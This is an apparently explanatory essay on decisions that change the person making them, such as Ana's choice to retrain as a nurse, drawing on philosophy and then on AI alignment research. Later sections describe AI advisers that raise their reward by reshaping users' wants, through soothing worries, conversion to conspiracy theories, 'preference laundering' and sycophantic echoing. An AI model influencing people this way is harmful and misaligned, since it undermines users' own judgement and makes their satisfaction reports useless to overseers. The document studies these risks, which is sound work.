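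The rest of the decision is much harder to model. In the financial simulation, both the choices and the results are amounts of money, and there are long records of how pay and investments behave. There are no comparable records of how a person's sense of purpose changes on a hospital ward. The theory also describes a person's preferences with two numbers, β and γ, and assumes both stay the same for life. A theory of careers would need to specify how much pay Ana should give up for more useful work or free evenings, and the right amount for her may be wrong for another accountant.

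Relationships are harder still, because the other person has their own plans and responds to what the user does. People also disagree about what counts as success. Advice based on a theory that measures success by the length of a marriage would favour staying in unhappy ones, while using average satisfaction instead might mean advising people to leave during a bad year they would have got through.

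Even in finance, though, Choukhmane and colleagues did not need the theory to be exactly right, because their main comparison relied on principles that hold across most versions of it, such as keeping some savings in reserve and spreading investments. Careers may have a few such principles, like finding out how many students finish a course and not resigning before securing a place on it. A developer could test a chatbot against these now and catch a reply that told Ana to resign tomorrow, but the tests would not settle whether she should become a nurse.

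## Choices whose value cannot be known in advance

Ana could look up nurses' pay, hours and drop-out rates and still not know what being a nurse is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this ignorance defeats the way most people make large personal decisions, which is to imagine each possible future and choose the one that seems best. More data would not help, because people can learn what an experience like this is like only by living through it. Paul's critics have good replies to the claim that nobody can make such a choice rationally, but they have less to say about the related complaint that people who rely on others' reports decide without understanding what they are choosing.

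### Two ways an experience can transform someone

An experience is epistemically transformative if it gives a person knowledge they could not have gained in any other way. The standard example comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. David Lewis, another philosopher, made the same point about Vegemite, a salty Australian spread he had never tasted.

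An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences, and with them what it is like to be that person. Such a change can occur separately from learning what a new experience is like. A first taste of Vegemite teaches people its flavor but rarely alters their priorities, while ten more years of accounting might make Ana value a predictable week above everything else without showing her anything new. A fully transformative experience does both, as falling in love can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Changed preferences raise the separate question of which self should decide, but Paul's argument about rational choice depends mainly on not knowing what the experience will be like.

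*Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes an extreme case. Someone has a single chance to become a vampire. All their friends have done it and love it. The friends drink only animal blood, and they say that life has a purpose it never had before, but that no human could understand why. The person can't compare the two lives, because they know only one of them. The friends' enthusiasm is hard to interpret, since it comes from people who now have a vampire's preferences.

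Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people cannot know the value of having a first child in advance. Someone who looks after a niece gets practice with nappies and bottles, but does not experience the hormonal changes, the exhaustion or the attachment that come with having their own child. Paul extends the argument to other decisions that shape a life, including choosing a career.

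### The argument

Paul's reasoning has four premises:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each possible outcome.
2. In a personal decision such as whether to have a child, the value that matters most lies in what living the outcome is like.
3. Nobody can know what a transformative experience is like before having it.
4. Someone who does not know what an outcome is like cannot rationally put a value on it.

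It follows that nobody can rationally decide to have a child, or to stay childless, because of what they think parenthood will be like. The conclusion does not apply to people who choose on other grounds, such as wanting an heir or needing help on a farm. Paul also accepts that if people who cannot have children grieve over the experience they believe they have missed, their grief is not rational, though she adds that it is not wrong or blameworthy.

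Suppose staying in accounting is worth 6 to Ana. To compare it with nursing, she would normally calculate nursing's expected value, but that requires a value for each way nursing could turn out. Rules for deciding without probabilities do not help, because they require these values too. The cautious rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and the optimistic rule, maximax, picks the option with the best possible outcome. If nursing could be worth either 3 or 8, maximin picks accounting and maximax picks nursing. But applying these rules requires the 3 and the 8, which Ana supposedly cannot know.

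### Probabilities for one's own future values

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, treats the missing values as one more thing to be uncertain about. Ana can list the values that nursing might turn out to have for her (u_1, u_2 and so on) and give each a probability:

expected value of nursing = p_1 × u_1 + p_2 × u_2 + …

Pettigrew's example is a survey of a large random sample from a person's own population, in which 70% value being a parent highly and 30% do not. Without other evidence, that person can reasonably be 70% confident of valuing it highly. If the same shares applied to nursing, with 8 as the high value and 3 as the low one, the expected value would be

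0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5

and retraining would be slightly better than staying. It would be better whenever the chance of the high value was above 60%.

Paul had considered and rejected a similar proposal, because describing an outcome as "Vegemite tastes delicious" does not tell someone how intense the pleasure would be, and she thinks only experience can do that. Pettigrew answers that possible values are just numbers, and people can gather evidence about which number is theirs without knowing the feelings behind it. This is convincing as long as other people's numbers mean the same thing on Ana's scale, which wellbeing surveys cannot guarantee. Accountants who became nurses would be especially useful to Ana, because each of them can rate both jobs on a single scale.

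### Knowing that something is good without knowing what it is like

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reject the fourth premise in *Expecting the Unexpected*. People who have never been tortured do not know what it is like, but they would be right to turn down a few dollars to undergo it. How an experience feels is different from how good it is, since two people can taste the same sugar and like it to different degrees. Someone can therefore have evidence about how good an experience would be without knowing how it would feel.

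Much of this evidence comes from testimony. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives visitors an experience that hardly anyone has had before. Thousands have tried it, all say they valued it greatly, and entry is free, so going in would clearly be rational. Behaviour is evidence too, since anyone can see that a dog racing around a beach is happy without knowing what it is like to be a dog. People can also reason from similar experiences. Someone who hates anchovies and soy sauce will probably dislike Vegemite, and a kindergarten teacher who loves the work has some evidence about whether they would value parenthood.

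They also point out that Paul's argument would apply to almost every decision, since almost any decision might lead to a new kind of experience. A first date might one day lead to having children, so anyone who had to assign a value to parenthood before accepting could never accept rationally. It is hard to believe that almost no decision can be made rationally.

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) agrees about testimony and also disputes the third premise. Harman had a sister seven years younger, watched a close friend raise a baby, and came to love that baby. Becoming a parent later felt much as she had imagined. She could not know beforehand whether her own baby would sleep well, but she had a good idea of what either possibility would be like. This is one person's recollection, and people can easily misremember what they expected. But the premise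 is that nobody can know, so even a few people like Harman would count against it.

According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul now agrees that testimony can be enough in cases like the Mystery Closet. She still sees a special problem where people value the same experience very differently, and her later work concentrates on high-stakes decisions. Dougherty and colleagues think the difficulty in such cases comes from poor evidence and has little to do with novelty. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though everyone knows what toothpaste is like.

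Ana's evidence may be of this kind. If it is compatible with any chance between 40% and 80% that she would value nursing highly, the expected value of retraining could be anything from 5 to 7, and she cannot use expected value to decide whether to give up a life worth 6. Dougherty and colleagues are probably right about the source of the problem, but knowing the source does not make her decision easier.

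Sincere testimony can also mislead. Harman argues that parents who love their children are reasonably glad to have had them, even if their own lives would have gone better without them. She therefore recommends asking what a person's judgement rests on. A father who can describe what he gained, what he gave up and how he might otherwise have lived gives much better evidence about parenthood than one who says only that he could not imagine life without his daughter, which shows his attachment to her.

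### Reasons beyond how it feels

The second premise is also open to doubt. Harman thinks parenthood is valuable mainly for its deep meaning, so it may be worth choosing even if it makes everyday life less happy. Similarly, Ana may want to become a nurse to help people. She can find out how much nurses help their patients without knowing what a night shift feels like, and she can work out what three years without pay would cost her.

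Paul accepts that people have such reasons, but replies that the experience itself may be so good or so bad that nothing else matters much. In a decision as important as having a child, she thinks the experience is much more likely to outweigh the other reasons than to be outweighed by them. This reply fits poorly with the rest of her argument, because it requires an estimate of the size of the experience's value, which she holds prospective parents cannot determine with any accuracy. If the estimate comes from parents' reports, it relies on testimony.

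### Statistics and authenticity

Paul thinks there is something wrong with basing such a choice on statistics, even if they can make it rational. She imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one only because the evidence shows that childless people do better. She also imagines Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a parent but has a child only because, in her world, the evidence favours parenthood. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because each woman has to ignore her own feelings to be rational. She argues that people also want to choose authentically, by considering their preferences from their own point of view. Pettigrew explains that Paul compares relying on statistics to obeying a moral code whose values one does not share, because she thinks both alienate people from their own decisions.

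Pettigrew replies that someone who consults a survey is trying to find out about themselves. They would stop relying on it if they learned that the respondents' values differed completely from their own in every other part of life, whereas someone who merely deferred to the majority would have no reason to stop. Dougherty and colleagues add that authenticity may require people to pursue their own preferences, but it does not require them to use imagination to predict what will satisfy those preferences. They see nothing bizarre in Anne changing her mind in response to new evidence.

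These replies show that learning from other people is not inauthentic. Sally's decision still seems odd, but a better explanation is that she has used her evidence badly. Her lifelong wish for a child is some evidence about how she would fare as a parent, and an average over everyone leaves it out. A good forecast would combine her wish with the average.

Forecasts answer only part of Paul's complaint. Paul (2019) points out that a woman who hears that she will be happier as a mother still does not know what being a mother will be like, and that knowing this can be important to her. Ana might trust a forecast that nursing would be worth 8 to her and still feel, however accurate the forecast was, that she was agreeing to something she did not understand.

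### Choosing in order to find out

Under Paul's solution, Ana could ask whether she wants to discover what nursing is like and who she would become, instead of guessing how much she would enjoy it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, a review of the book, explains that people can assess this "revelatory value" of a new experience beforehand and compare it with carrying on as they are.

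The proposal suits small decisions. Paul uses the example of durian, which some call the king of fruits and others say is like eating ice cream beside a sewer. A traveller can order it for breakfast out of curiosity and will lose little if it is disgusting. But Ana might satisfy her curiosity about nursing within a year or two and then have decades of the job ahead of her. Discovery also can't be a sufficient reason to choose an experience, since being tortured would be a discovery too. How much someone should want to find out what an experience is like depends partly on whether it is likely to be good, so Ana would still need to estimate how good nursing would be for her, which Paul's proposal was meant to avoid.

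*Choosing to be changed* raises the further objection that choosing only for discovery leaves out moral reasons and a person's practical identity, roughly the roles and commitments through which they understand their life. If Ana had promised to pay for her sister's studies, she would still be bound by that promise, however curious she was about hospital wards.

### Strangers' reports and imagination

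Psychologists have tested whether people predict their feelings better from a description of an event or from someone else's reaction to it. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues published two such experiments in 2009. In the first, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute "speed date" with a male student. According to Time, some saw his photograph and a short profile, with details such as his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only how another woman had rated a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Women who had only the rating predicted their enjoyment more accurately. Hinterthuer, in *Peers Know You Better Than You Do*, loosely describes this as half as many wrong predictions.

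Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) describes the second experiment, in which participants predicted how they would feel about negative feedback on their personality from a peer. Those who learned only how a stranger had felt on receiving the feedback made better predictions than those who read the feedback itself. In both experiments, participants expected the opposite result. Even after the speed dates in the first experiment, both groups of women said they would strongly prefer to have a photograph and profile of their next date.

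The experiments were small, with 25 participants in the speed-dating experiment and 88 in the feedback experiment, according to the abstract quoted in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009). According to a later National Science Foundation grant report, the team replicated the results in Korea, and strangers' reactions were as useful as friends', although people expected friends' reactions to be better.

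Gilbert and his co-authors say that another person's report is a better guide than one's own imagination when people react similarly to events and imagine them badly, and a worse guide when people react differently and imagine events well. They add that nobody knows which situation is more typical of everyday life.

A simple model makes the condition more exact. Suppose people's ratings of an experience vary around the average with a standard deviation of σ. If Ana predicts her own rating from the average of n randomly chosen people, her typical error is

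σ × √(1 + 1/n)

With one stranger the error is about 1.4 × σ, because both Ana and the stranger may be unusual. As n grows, the error falls towards σ but never below it. Suppose σ is 1.5 and Ana's error when she imagines nursing is typically 2 points. Asking one stranger would give an error of 2.1, slightly worse than imagining, while asking a hundred would reduce it to 1.5. But if people differed twice as much, with a σ of 3, imagining nursing would be more accurate than asking any number of nurses chosen at random.

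Speed dating is a favourable test of relying on a stranger's report, because every woman who rated a particular man had met him for five minutes. Two nurses may work on different wards under different managers, and their reports may come years after the events. Ana also cares about more than enjoyment. Gilbert acknowledges some of these limits in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010). He says that the other person's experience should be recent and that the method works poorly when reactions vary widely. He thinks such variation is rare, and predicts that two random people who ranked all human experiences from best to worst would agree almost completely.

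They might well agree that falling in love is better than breaking a leg. But Ana is choosing between two decent jobs, which would rank close together, so modest differences between people could reverse the order of the jobs. She is probably also worse at imagining long periods, since she has to picture thousands of ordinary days instead of five minutes. The experiments support asking nurses what the job is like, but they do not show that a nurse's answer will predict Ana's happiness at 44 better than she can.

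### Learning from many people's accounts

A language model's training text contains far more accounts of new careers, births and illnesses than any friend could hear. Harman describes a human adviser with this kind of knowledge, who is trusted by an imaginary woman named Cecile. Cecile cannot picture what being a parent would be like. The adviser tells her that parenthood is worthwhile for the vast majority of people, and that it enriches the lives of the vast majority of those with her personality and circumstances. Harman argues that if this is true and Cecile has good reason to trust the adviser, she can know it and rationally decide to have a child.

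A chatbot could say the same to Ana about nursing, but she would need a reason to believe that it reflected what happened to people like her. People who write about changing careers are not a random sample of those who did it, and few of them record how they felt before the change, during it and many years later. A confident claim about "most people who retrain in their thirties" may therefore be based more on the stories people like to tell than on a count of results. Follow-up surveys of nursing students would be a better basis for it.

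Even with perfect records, more accounts can reduce the error only to σ, the limit in the formula. Reducing it further requires information about Ana, and in the panel studies such details improved predictions only modestly. No record can show how much Ana will later value nursing, because she has not formed that judgment yet.

Ana does not have that valuation either, but she has evidence the model lacks unless she shares it, such as how she felt during the month she spent looking after a sick relative. Combining her forecast with the model's can be more accurate than using either alone. If Ana's forecast is typically wrong by 2 points and the model's by 2.5, and their errors are unrelated, an average that gives more weight to the better forecast has a typical error of about 1.6. This gain depends on the model's forecast being independent of hers. A sycophantic chatbot that inferred Ana's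 hopes from her question and repeated them would add almost nothing to her own forecast, though it might make her more confident in it.

All of these forecasts are about how Ana would rate nursing once she was a nurse. She might rate it highly because she had come to want what nursing offers, much as the vampires came to like blood. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not settle whether that later rating gives her a reason to choose nursing while she is still an accountant.

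## Choices that change the person who judges them

Suppose Ana could find out how she would rate both careers from 0 to 10, today and at 44.

| | Accounting | Nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana today | 6 | 4 |
| Ana after ten years as a nurse | 3 | 9 |
| Ana after ten more years in accounting | 7 | 4 |

An accountant who is deciding whether to retrain for another career prefers accounting today, but she will be glad of her choice whether she retrains or stays. None of these judgments is a forecasting error, so better data would not help her choose. A developer who asked her at 44 whether she had received good advice would probably hear yes either way.

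Comparing the 9 with the 7 makes sense only if Ana the nurse and Ana the accountant mean the same thing by a point. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, likens combining ratings from different scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. Halving the nurse's ratings and adding 2 gives 6.5 for nursing and 3.5 for accounting. These numbers represent her preferences just as well, but now the accountant's 7 is higher. One way to put everyone on the same scale is to give each self's favourite option a 1 and the other a 0. Both later selves then give their own job a 1, and accounting wins because Ana prefers it today. But this assumes that every self cares equally about the difference between the jobs, and whether they do is part of what Ana needs to know.

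### Whose preferences should decide

*Big Decisions*, an essay by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. She thought decision theory likewise suits only middle-sized decisions. *Opting*, an earlier summary of her view, distinguishes "opting", a choice that transforms the person who makes it, from conversion and drifting. Ana has been drifting for two years. Staying would change her too, since her rating of accounting would rise from 6 to 7, so she can't avoid the problem by doing nothing.

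Ana could follow the preferences she has today. They are the only ones she has, and a choice based on values she doesn't share would hardly seem to be hers. Shemmer explains in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that some philosophers hold that only current desires are basic sources of reasons. The main objection is that future desires sometimes matter now. Pettigrew imagines Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a trip to a theme park when he is 90. He loves fast rides today but probably won't at 90, so it would be silly to pay. A defender of present preferences can reply that Erik now wants to enjoy himself at 90, which the trip would not achieve. Similarly, if Ana rates nursing 4 because she expects to dislike it, her later rating of 9 corrects a mistake. But if she rates it 4 because she cares little about what the work offers,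 the 9 reflects a change in her values, and a rule of following present preferences ignores it.

One reason to follow later preferences is that the later self has to live with the result. Following them seems right for matters of taste. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a diner chooses between two menus. With the first, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then gets the sorbet. With the second, the pill makes them hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and they get the ice cream. The first menu is plainly better, whatever the diner liked beforehand. Following later preferences is much less attractive for values, because it favours any change that makes a person easier to please, including changes they would now find appalling.

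Pettigrew's own solution is to give weight to every self. He treats a person as something like a company, with the present self as its chief executive, deciding on behalf of selves who will take over later. Each option's value is a weighted average of how the present self rates it and how the self that it would produce rates it. If w is the weight of Ana's present self, and her ratings share a scale, then

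nursing = w × 4 + (1 − w) × 9

accounting = w × 6 + (1 − w) × 7

Both equal 6.5 when w is one half. She should retrain if the present gets less weight than that, and stay if it gets more. This approach is attractive because it counts every self who has to live with the decision. It can also count past selves. According to Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short statement of Pettigrew's view, a person may owe something to earlier selves whose sacrifices they now benefit from, such as the 22-year-old Ana who spent her evenings studying for accountancy exams.

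The difficulty is choosing the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that rationality requires only that they add up to one, so the theory can support either choice. In one of the book's cases, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets once he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando may reasonably favour his present values because he is more closely connected to his present self. Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and would prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should buy the portraits.

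Weighting by closeness also favours options that change the person less. If Ana gives the future accountant a weight of 0.5 but the less familiar nurse only 0.3, accounting scores 6.5 and nursing 5.5. Pettigrew also shows that the result can depend on how detailed the descriptions of the options are. In one example, adopting a child scores 2 if it is described only as "becoming a parent", but 0 if the description includes whether the child is introverted or extroverted and how the parent's preferences would shift over time. Not adopting scores 1 in both cases. He proposes describing options in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves cares about, which is hard for someone who doesn't yet know what their future selves will value.

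### Learning a value, or committing to one

Neither of the remaining approaches requires Ana to pick a set of preferences and calculate. One is the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, which Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains as rational work towards caring about something new that one only partly understands. On this view, Ana's 4 may be an early stage of learning what is good about nursing. If she volunteers on a ward because she suspects there is more to the work than she can see, she has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, which she will fully understand only if she learns to value nursing. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* argues that learning to value something is different from satisfying values one already has.

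This approach fits how people change. Thomason notes in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, that people who become parents have usually spent a long time imagining it and watching other people's children, so the decision is only one step in a gradual process. But it is hard to tell whether someone has learned or merely changed. Ana the nurse would say she had learned the value of being useful, and Ana the accountant the value of a calm life. Both may be right, but someone who gradually joined a cult would also describe the change as learning.

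Chang (2015) puts more emphasis on the will. The paper, on transformative choices, opens with a joke in which an angel offers the head of a philosophy department wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. She chooses wisdom, is transformed, and says, "I should have taken the money." Chang thinks the options in a hard choice are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. If Ana's careers were exactly equal, a small pay rise at her firm would settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't. Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions* quotes Chang's claim that people can then create "will-based reasons". By committing herself to nursing, Ana would give herself a reason to be a nurse that she did not have before.

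This explains why someone who knows all the facts might still feel that a decision is theirs to make. But it is puzzling how anyone could create a reason just by willing it, as Chang acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*. The account also applies only when the existing reasons don't settle the choice. If nursing would be bad for Ana, committing to it should not make it good, so she still has to find out whether the two careers are on a par.

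### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often make such decisions by asking which choice they will be glad of. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, sets out what this has to assume. Applied to Ana, the argument is:

1. If Ana retrains, she will later prefer to have retrained, and that preference will be reasonable.
2. If she can foresee that she will reasonably prefer something later, and she will be in no worse position to judge then, she should prefer it now.
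3. So she should prefer to retrain now, and should therefore do it.

The first premise can fail if the later preference rests on misleading evidence, or if the choice impairs the person's judgement, as a drug might. But a later preference can be reasonable even when the alternative would have been better, as when parents are glad they had the children they love. In Harman's example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby. She later accepts that her life would have gone better if she had waited, but she does not wish that she had.

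Harman therefore rejects the second premise. What it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves and what sort of person one is, which can change. The girl does not yet love a child, so her later reason for having one is not a reason she has now. The premise looks plausible because something similar may hold for beliefs. If Ana knew that she would have good grounds tomorrow to believe something, she might as well believe it today, because the standard for beliefs is always the truth, which stays the same.

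The girl would be glad either way, since she would also love a child born later. Harman thinks pointing this out doesn't solve the problem, because the girl might conclude that both choices are reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen is not. She also can't settle it by asking which choice would make her more glad. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would leave the whole family worse off, yet Mary would be passionately glad to have had the child and only mildly glad to have been prudent and stopped at four. This is another reason to be cautious about comparing Ana's 9 with her 7, even if both are on the same scale.

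Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad is usually good evidence. Someone who will be glad to have worked tonight instead of going to the cinema will be glad because working is better. Pettigrew calls such reasoning "always deeply mistaken" because it compares the wrong ratings. It uses the nurse's ratings of nursing and accounting (9 and 3), but Ana should compare the nurse's rating of nursing with the accountant's rating of accounting (9 and 7), along with her present ratings. The disagreement matters little when values stay the same, because both later selves would then agree on how to rate each option. Pettigrew's objection is stronger when a choice changes someone's values. In Ana's case, the expected gladness suggests that nursing is better by 6 points, while the relevant comparison gives it an advantage of at most 2.

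### Wanting only what is available

People can also stop wanting things because they can't have them. The philosopher Jon Elster's model for these adaptive preferences was the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum, another philosopher, applied the idea to women who say they are content without schooling or protection from violence because they have never had a realistic prospect of either. She argued that governments should not take such contentment as proof that nothing is wrong, and should judge lives partly by what people are able to do and be.

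Ana's 7 for accounting after ten more years might be of this kind. If she stays because she can't afford the fees, she may gradually persuade herself that she never wanted to be a nurse. An adviser could test this by asking whether she would still prefer accounting if somebody paid for her nursing training. But the test is imperfect, because a preference that began as consolation can become sincere, and by 44 she might turn down the money.

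The idea is also easy to misuse, because anyone who disagrees with another person's preferences can call them adaptive. Harman mentions the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who criticises people for treating a deaf person's preference for their own life as sour grapes. Harman agrees that the preference need not be misguided, but denies that it shows deafness to be as good as hearing. She assumes that hearing is better, which many deaf people dispute. An adviser can therefore accept that it is reasonable for a person to be glad of their life without treating that gladness as evidence that someone else should choose the same.

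### When an AI system causes the change

So far Ana's job has changed what she wants, but her adviser could change it too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she asked for help.

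Their model extends ordinary reinforcement learning. Besides the state of the world, s, it includes the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge things, such as values, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action a can change both the world and the person:

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with a probability that depends on s, θ and a

Different θs can rate the same event differently, so developers have to decide which θ counts. Ana's situation is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, meaning that no way of behaving is best according to every θ she could come to have.

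They compare eight possible objectives. The table's last column applies each one to Ana, assuming that she would stay in accounting without the adviser and that her ratings are all on the same scale.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness | Advice to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please | Retrain |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed | Retrain |
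| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences | Stay |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the AI | Gives up on improvements the AI could bring | Stay |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction | Stay |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Can still reward harmful influence | Stay |
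| Privileged reward | One "correct" set | Somebody has to choose it | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each of which must find the AI no worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction | Stay |

Real-time reward tries to please people as they are at each moment, but it can still favor a system that changes what they want. Suppose Bob does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories. The first one it shows him scores −100 but makes him a believer, and each further one scores +100, so the total is positive by the third. Final reward is worse because it scores even the first step by the preferences of the converted Bob, who approves of it. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles final reward, since people judge a model's answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

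Initial reward would protect Bob as long as he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but it would also hold back people who need to change. A therapy chatbot built this way could go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because its user endorsed them at the start. Initial reward can also change people for the worse. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

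ParetoUD avoids these problems by allowing only changes that every possible version of the person would accept. Ana prefers accounting today, so ParetoUD rules out encouraging her to retrain as a nurse, even though as a nurse ten years from now she would rate her life 9.

The result also depends on how far ahead a system plans. Suppose that each year in accounting is worth 7, each of three years in nursing school is worth 2, and each year as a nurse is worth 9. Compared with staying in accounting, retraining loses 15 points during school and then gains 2 a year, so Ana comes out ahead only after more than ten years. A system trained on real-time reward over five years would have no incentive to turn her into a nurse, but one trained over fifteen years would. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for a simple class of cases, that if a permanent change in someone's preferences raises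 their average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring it about. Short horizons don't guarantee safety, though, because clickbait raises reward immediately.

An AI adviser can change the person who later judges its advice, which is a problem for every proposal to train on outcomes that take years. Waiting for later evidence can expose false hopes, but it also gives the system time to change the person who provides that evidence and to benefit from the change. The proof behind hindsight feedback assumes that preferences stay fixed, so it does not cover this case.

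An AI adviser scored on a person's later satisfaction might raise its score by changing what that person wants. Suppose Ana has five aims for her working life, and her satisfaction is ten times the share of them that she meets. Accounting meets three, which gives 6. A good adviser might help her meet a fourth, perhaps by finding her a job in a hospital's finance office, and raise her score to 8. Another adviser might convince her over several years that her two unmet aims were childish. She would then meet three aims out of three and score 10, with the same job as before. Her report would be sincere, and checking the accuracy of the adviser's statements would not reveal a problem. But people also give up aims for good reasons, and her score would be the same if she had dropped those two because she had grown wiser.

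Personalisation may make such influence easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalised models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to serve those wishes. Tying a system to someone's past preferences does not solve the problem either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that such a system will fit the person less and less well as they and their society change.

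### Separating legitimate influence from manipulation

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond to Carroll and colleagues, whose ParetoUD they consider too cautious to be useful. They think that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They propose that an AI system should improve people's wellbeing within limits, rather than pursue a single objective. The system should not increase conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. The person should endorse the result afterwards, and the system should not shift their preferences too far or too fast. For this last limit, they measure how far a person's expected preferences with the AI system differ from those under some baseline, and cap both the total difference and the change at each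 step.

How much an adviser has changed someone depends on the baseline. An adviser that helps Ana become a nurse has changed her a great deal compared with her staying in accounting, but perhaps very little compared with her seeing a good human careers adviser. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary, and suggest a human tutor as the standard for education. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences result from addiction or discrimination, which is the problem of adaptive preferences again. They don't say how large the caps should be, so their proposal is closer to a list of things to measure than to a finished rule.

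Mathematics alone is not enough to identify manipulation because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can describe good or bad influence, depending on the situation. If Bob disliked classical music until a system played him enough of it, his scores could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy example, but most people would see no harm. There are three tests for telling such cases apart, but each has a weakness.

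One test of an influence is whether it would still work if the person knew about it. An adviser that says "I am encouraging you to care less about being useful, because you will then report higher satisfaction" would probably not persuade Ana. But openness does not always protect people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattering advice, a reply influenced people just as much when they believed it came from an AI. A developer may also be unable to disclose an influence that emerged from training without anyone intending it.

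Asking for consent beforehand respects the person who is about to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it a little less. He could spend more time with a light-hearted friend, hoping to pick up the friend's attitude. If he asked a chatbot to help him loosen up, it would hardly be manipulating him. However, people cannot fully understand what they are agreeing to if, as Paul argues, some experiences are impossible to imagine in advance. Consent also gives the earlier self power over the later one. In another version of Alice's story, she tells her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant must either override her present wishes or make her earlier request pointless.

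Endorsement on reflection tests whether the person approves of the change after having time to think about it. It is the most natural test for Ana, who could say at 44 whether she was happy with how her adviser had influenced her. But the influence may have produced the approval. Bob endorses his conversion after it happens, and Kanwal and Tran's version of the test uses the person's preferences at the end, so it would count his endorsement in the system's favour. They therefore combine the test with limits on false beliefs and on the amount of change, though a slow and truthful campaign against Ana's aims might stay within those limits too.

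Requiring a person's approval both before and after a change would block Bob's conversion. This rule can be less restrictive than ParetoUD, because a person can approve of a change without already having the preferences it would bring. Giang, for example, prefers seriousness but wants to prefer it less. Ana could likewise rate nursing 4 today and hope to become someone who rates it 9, or she could find that prospect as unwelcome as Bob finds conspiracy theories. Her ratings of the two jobs would be the same in both cases, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express the difference. An adviser would have to ask her which changes in herself she would welcome, and do so before it began to influence her answer.

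## How an AI adviser can help while the outcome is unknown

Ana wants an answer this week rather than in ten years. Several proposals cover what an adviser should do in the meantime, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Approach | What the adviser has to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training for long-term benefit | Learn from later regret, progress and wellbeing | Studies of what goes wrong without it, but no trial of a finished system |
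| Written principles | Follow a developer's published guidance on users' interests | Statements of intent, but no results from users' lives |
| Leaving the judgement to the user | Set out interpretations and options instead of deciding | Data on how people ask, but not on how their decisions turn out |
| Decision aids | Explain the options and help people weigh them by their own values | More than 200 trials, all in medicine |

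A developer could use all four at once.

### A mode trained for long-term benefit

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to train and test at least one widely available mode for long-term wellbeing, which users would switch on themselves. Providers would still aim for user approval on tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge the result at once. In the wellbeing mode, users would choose a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. If Ana asked about nursing, the concierge might list the application deadlines, and the collaborator might work through her budget. The coach might ask why, after two years, she has never spent a day on a ward. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement by pointing to her own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it or change its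 role.

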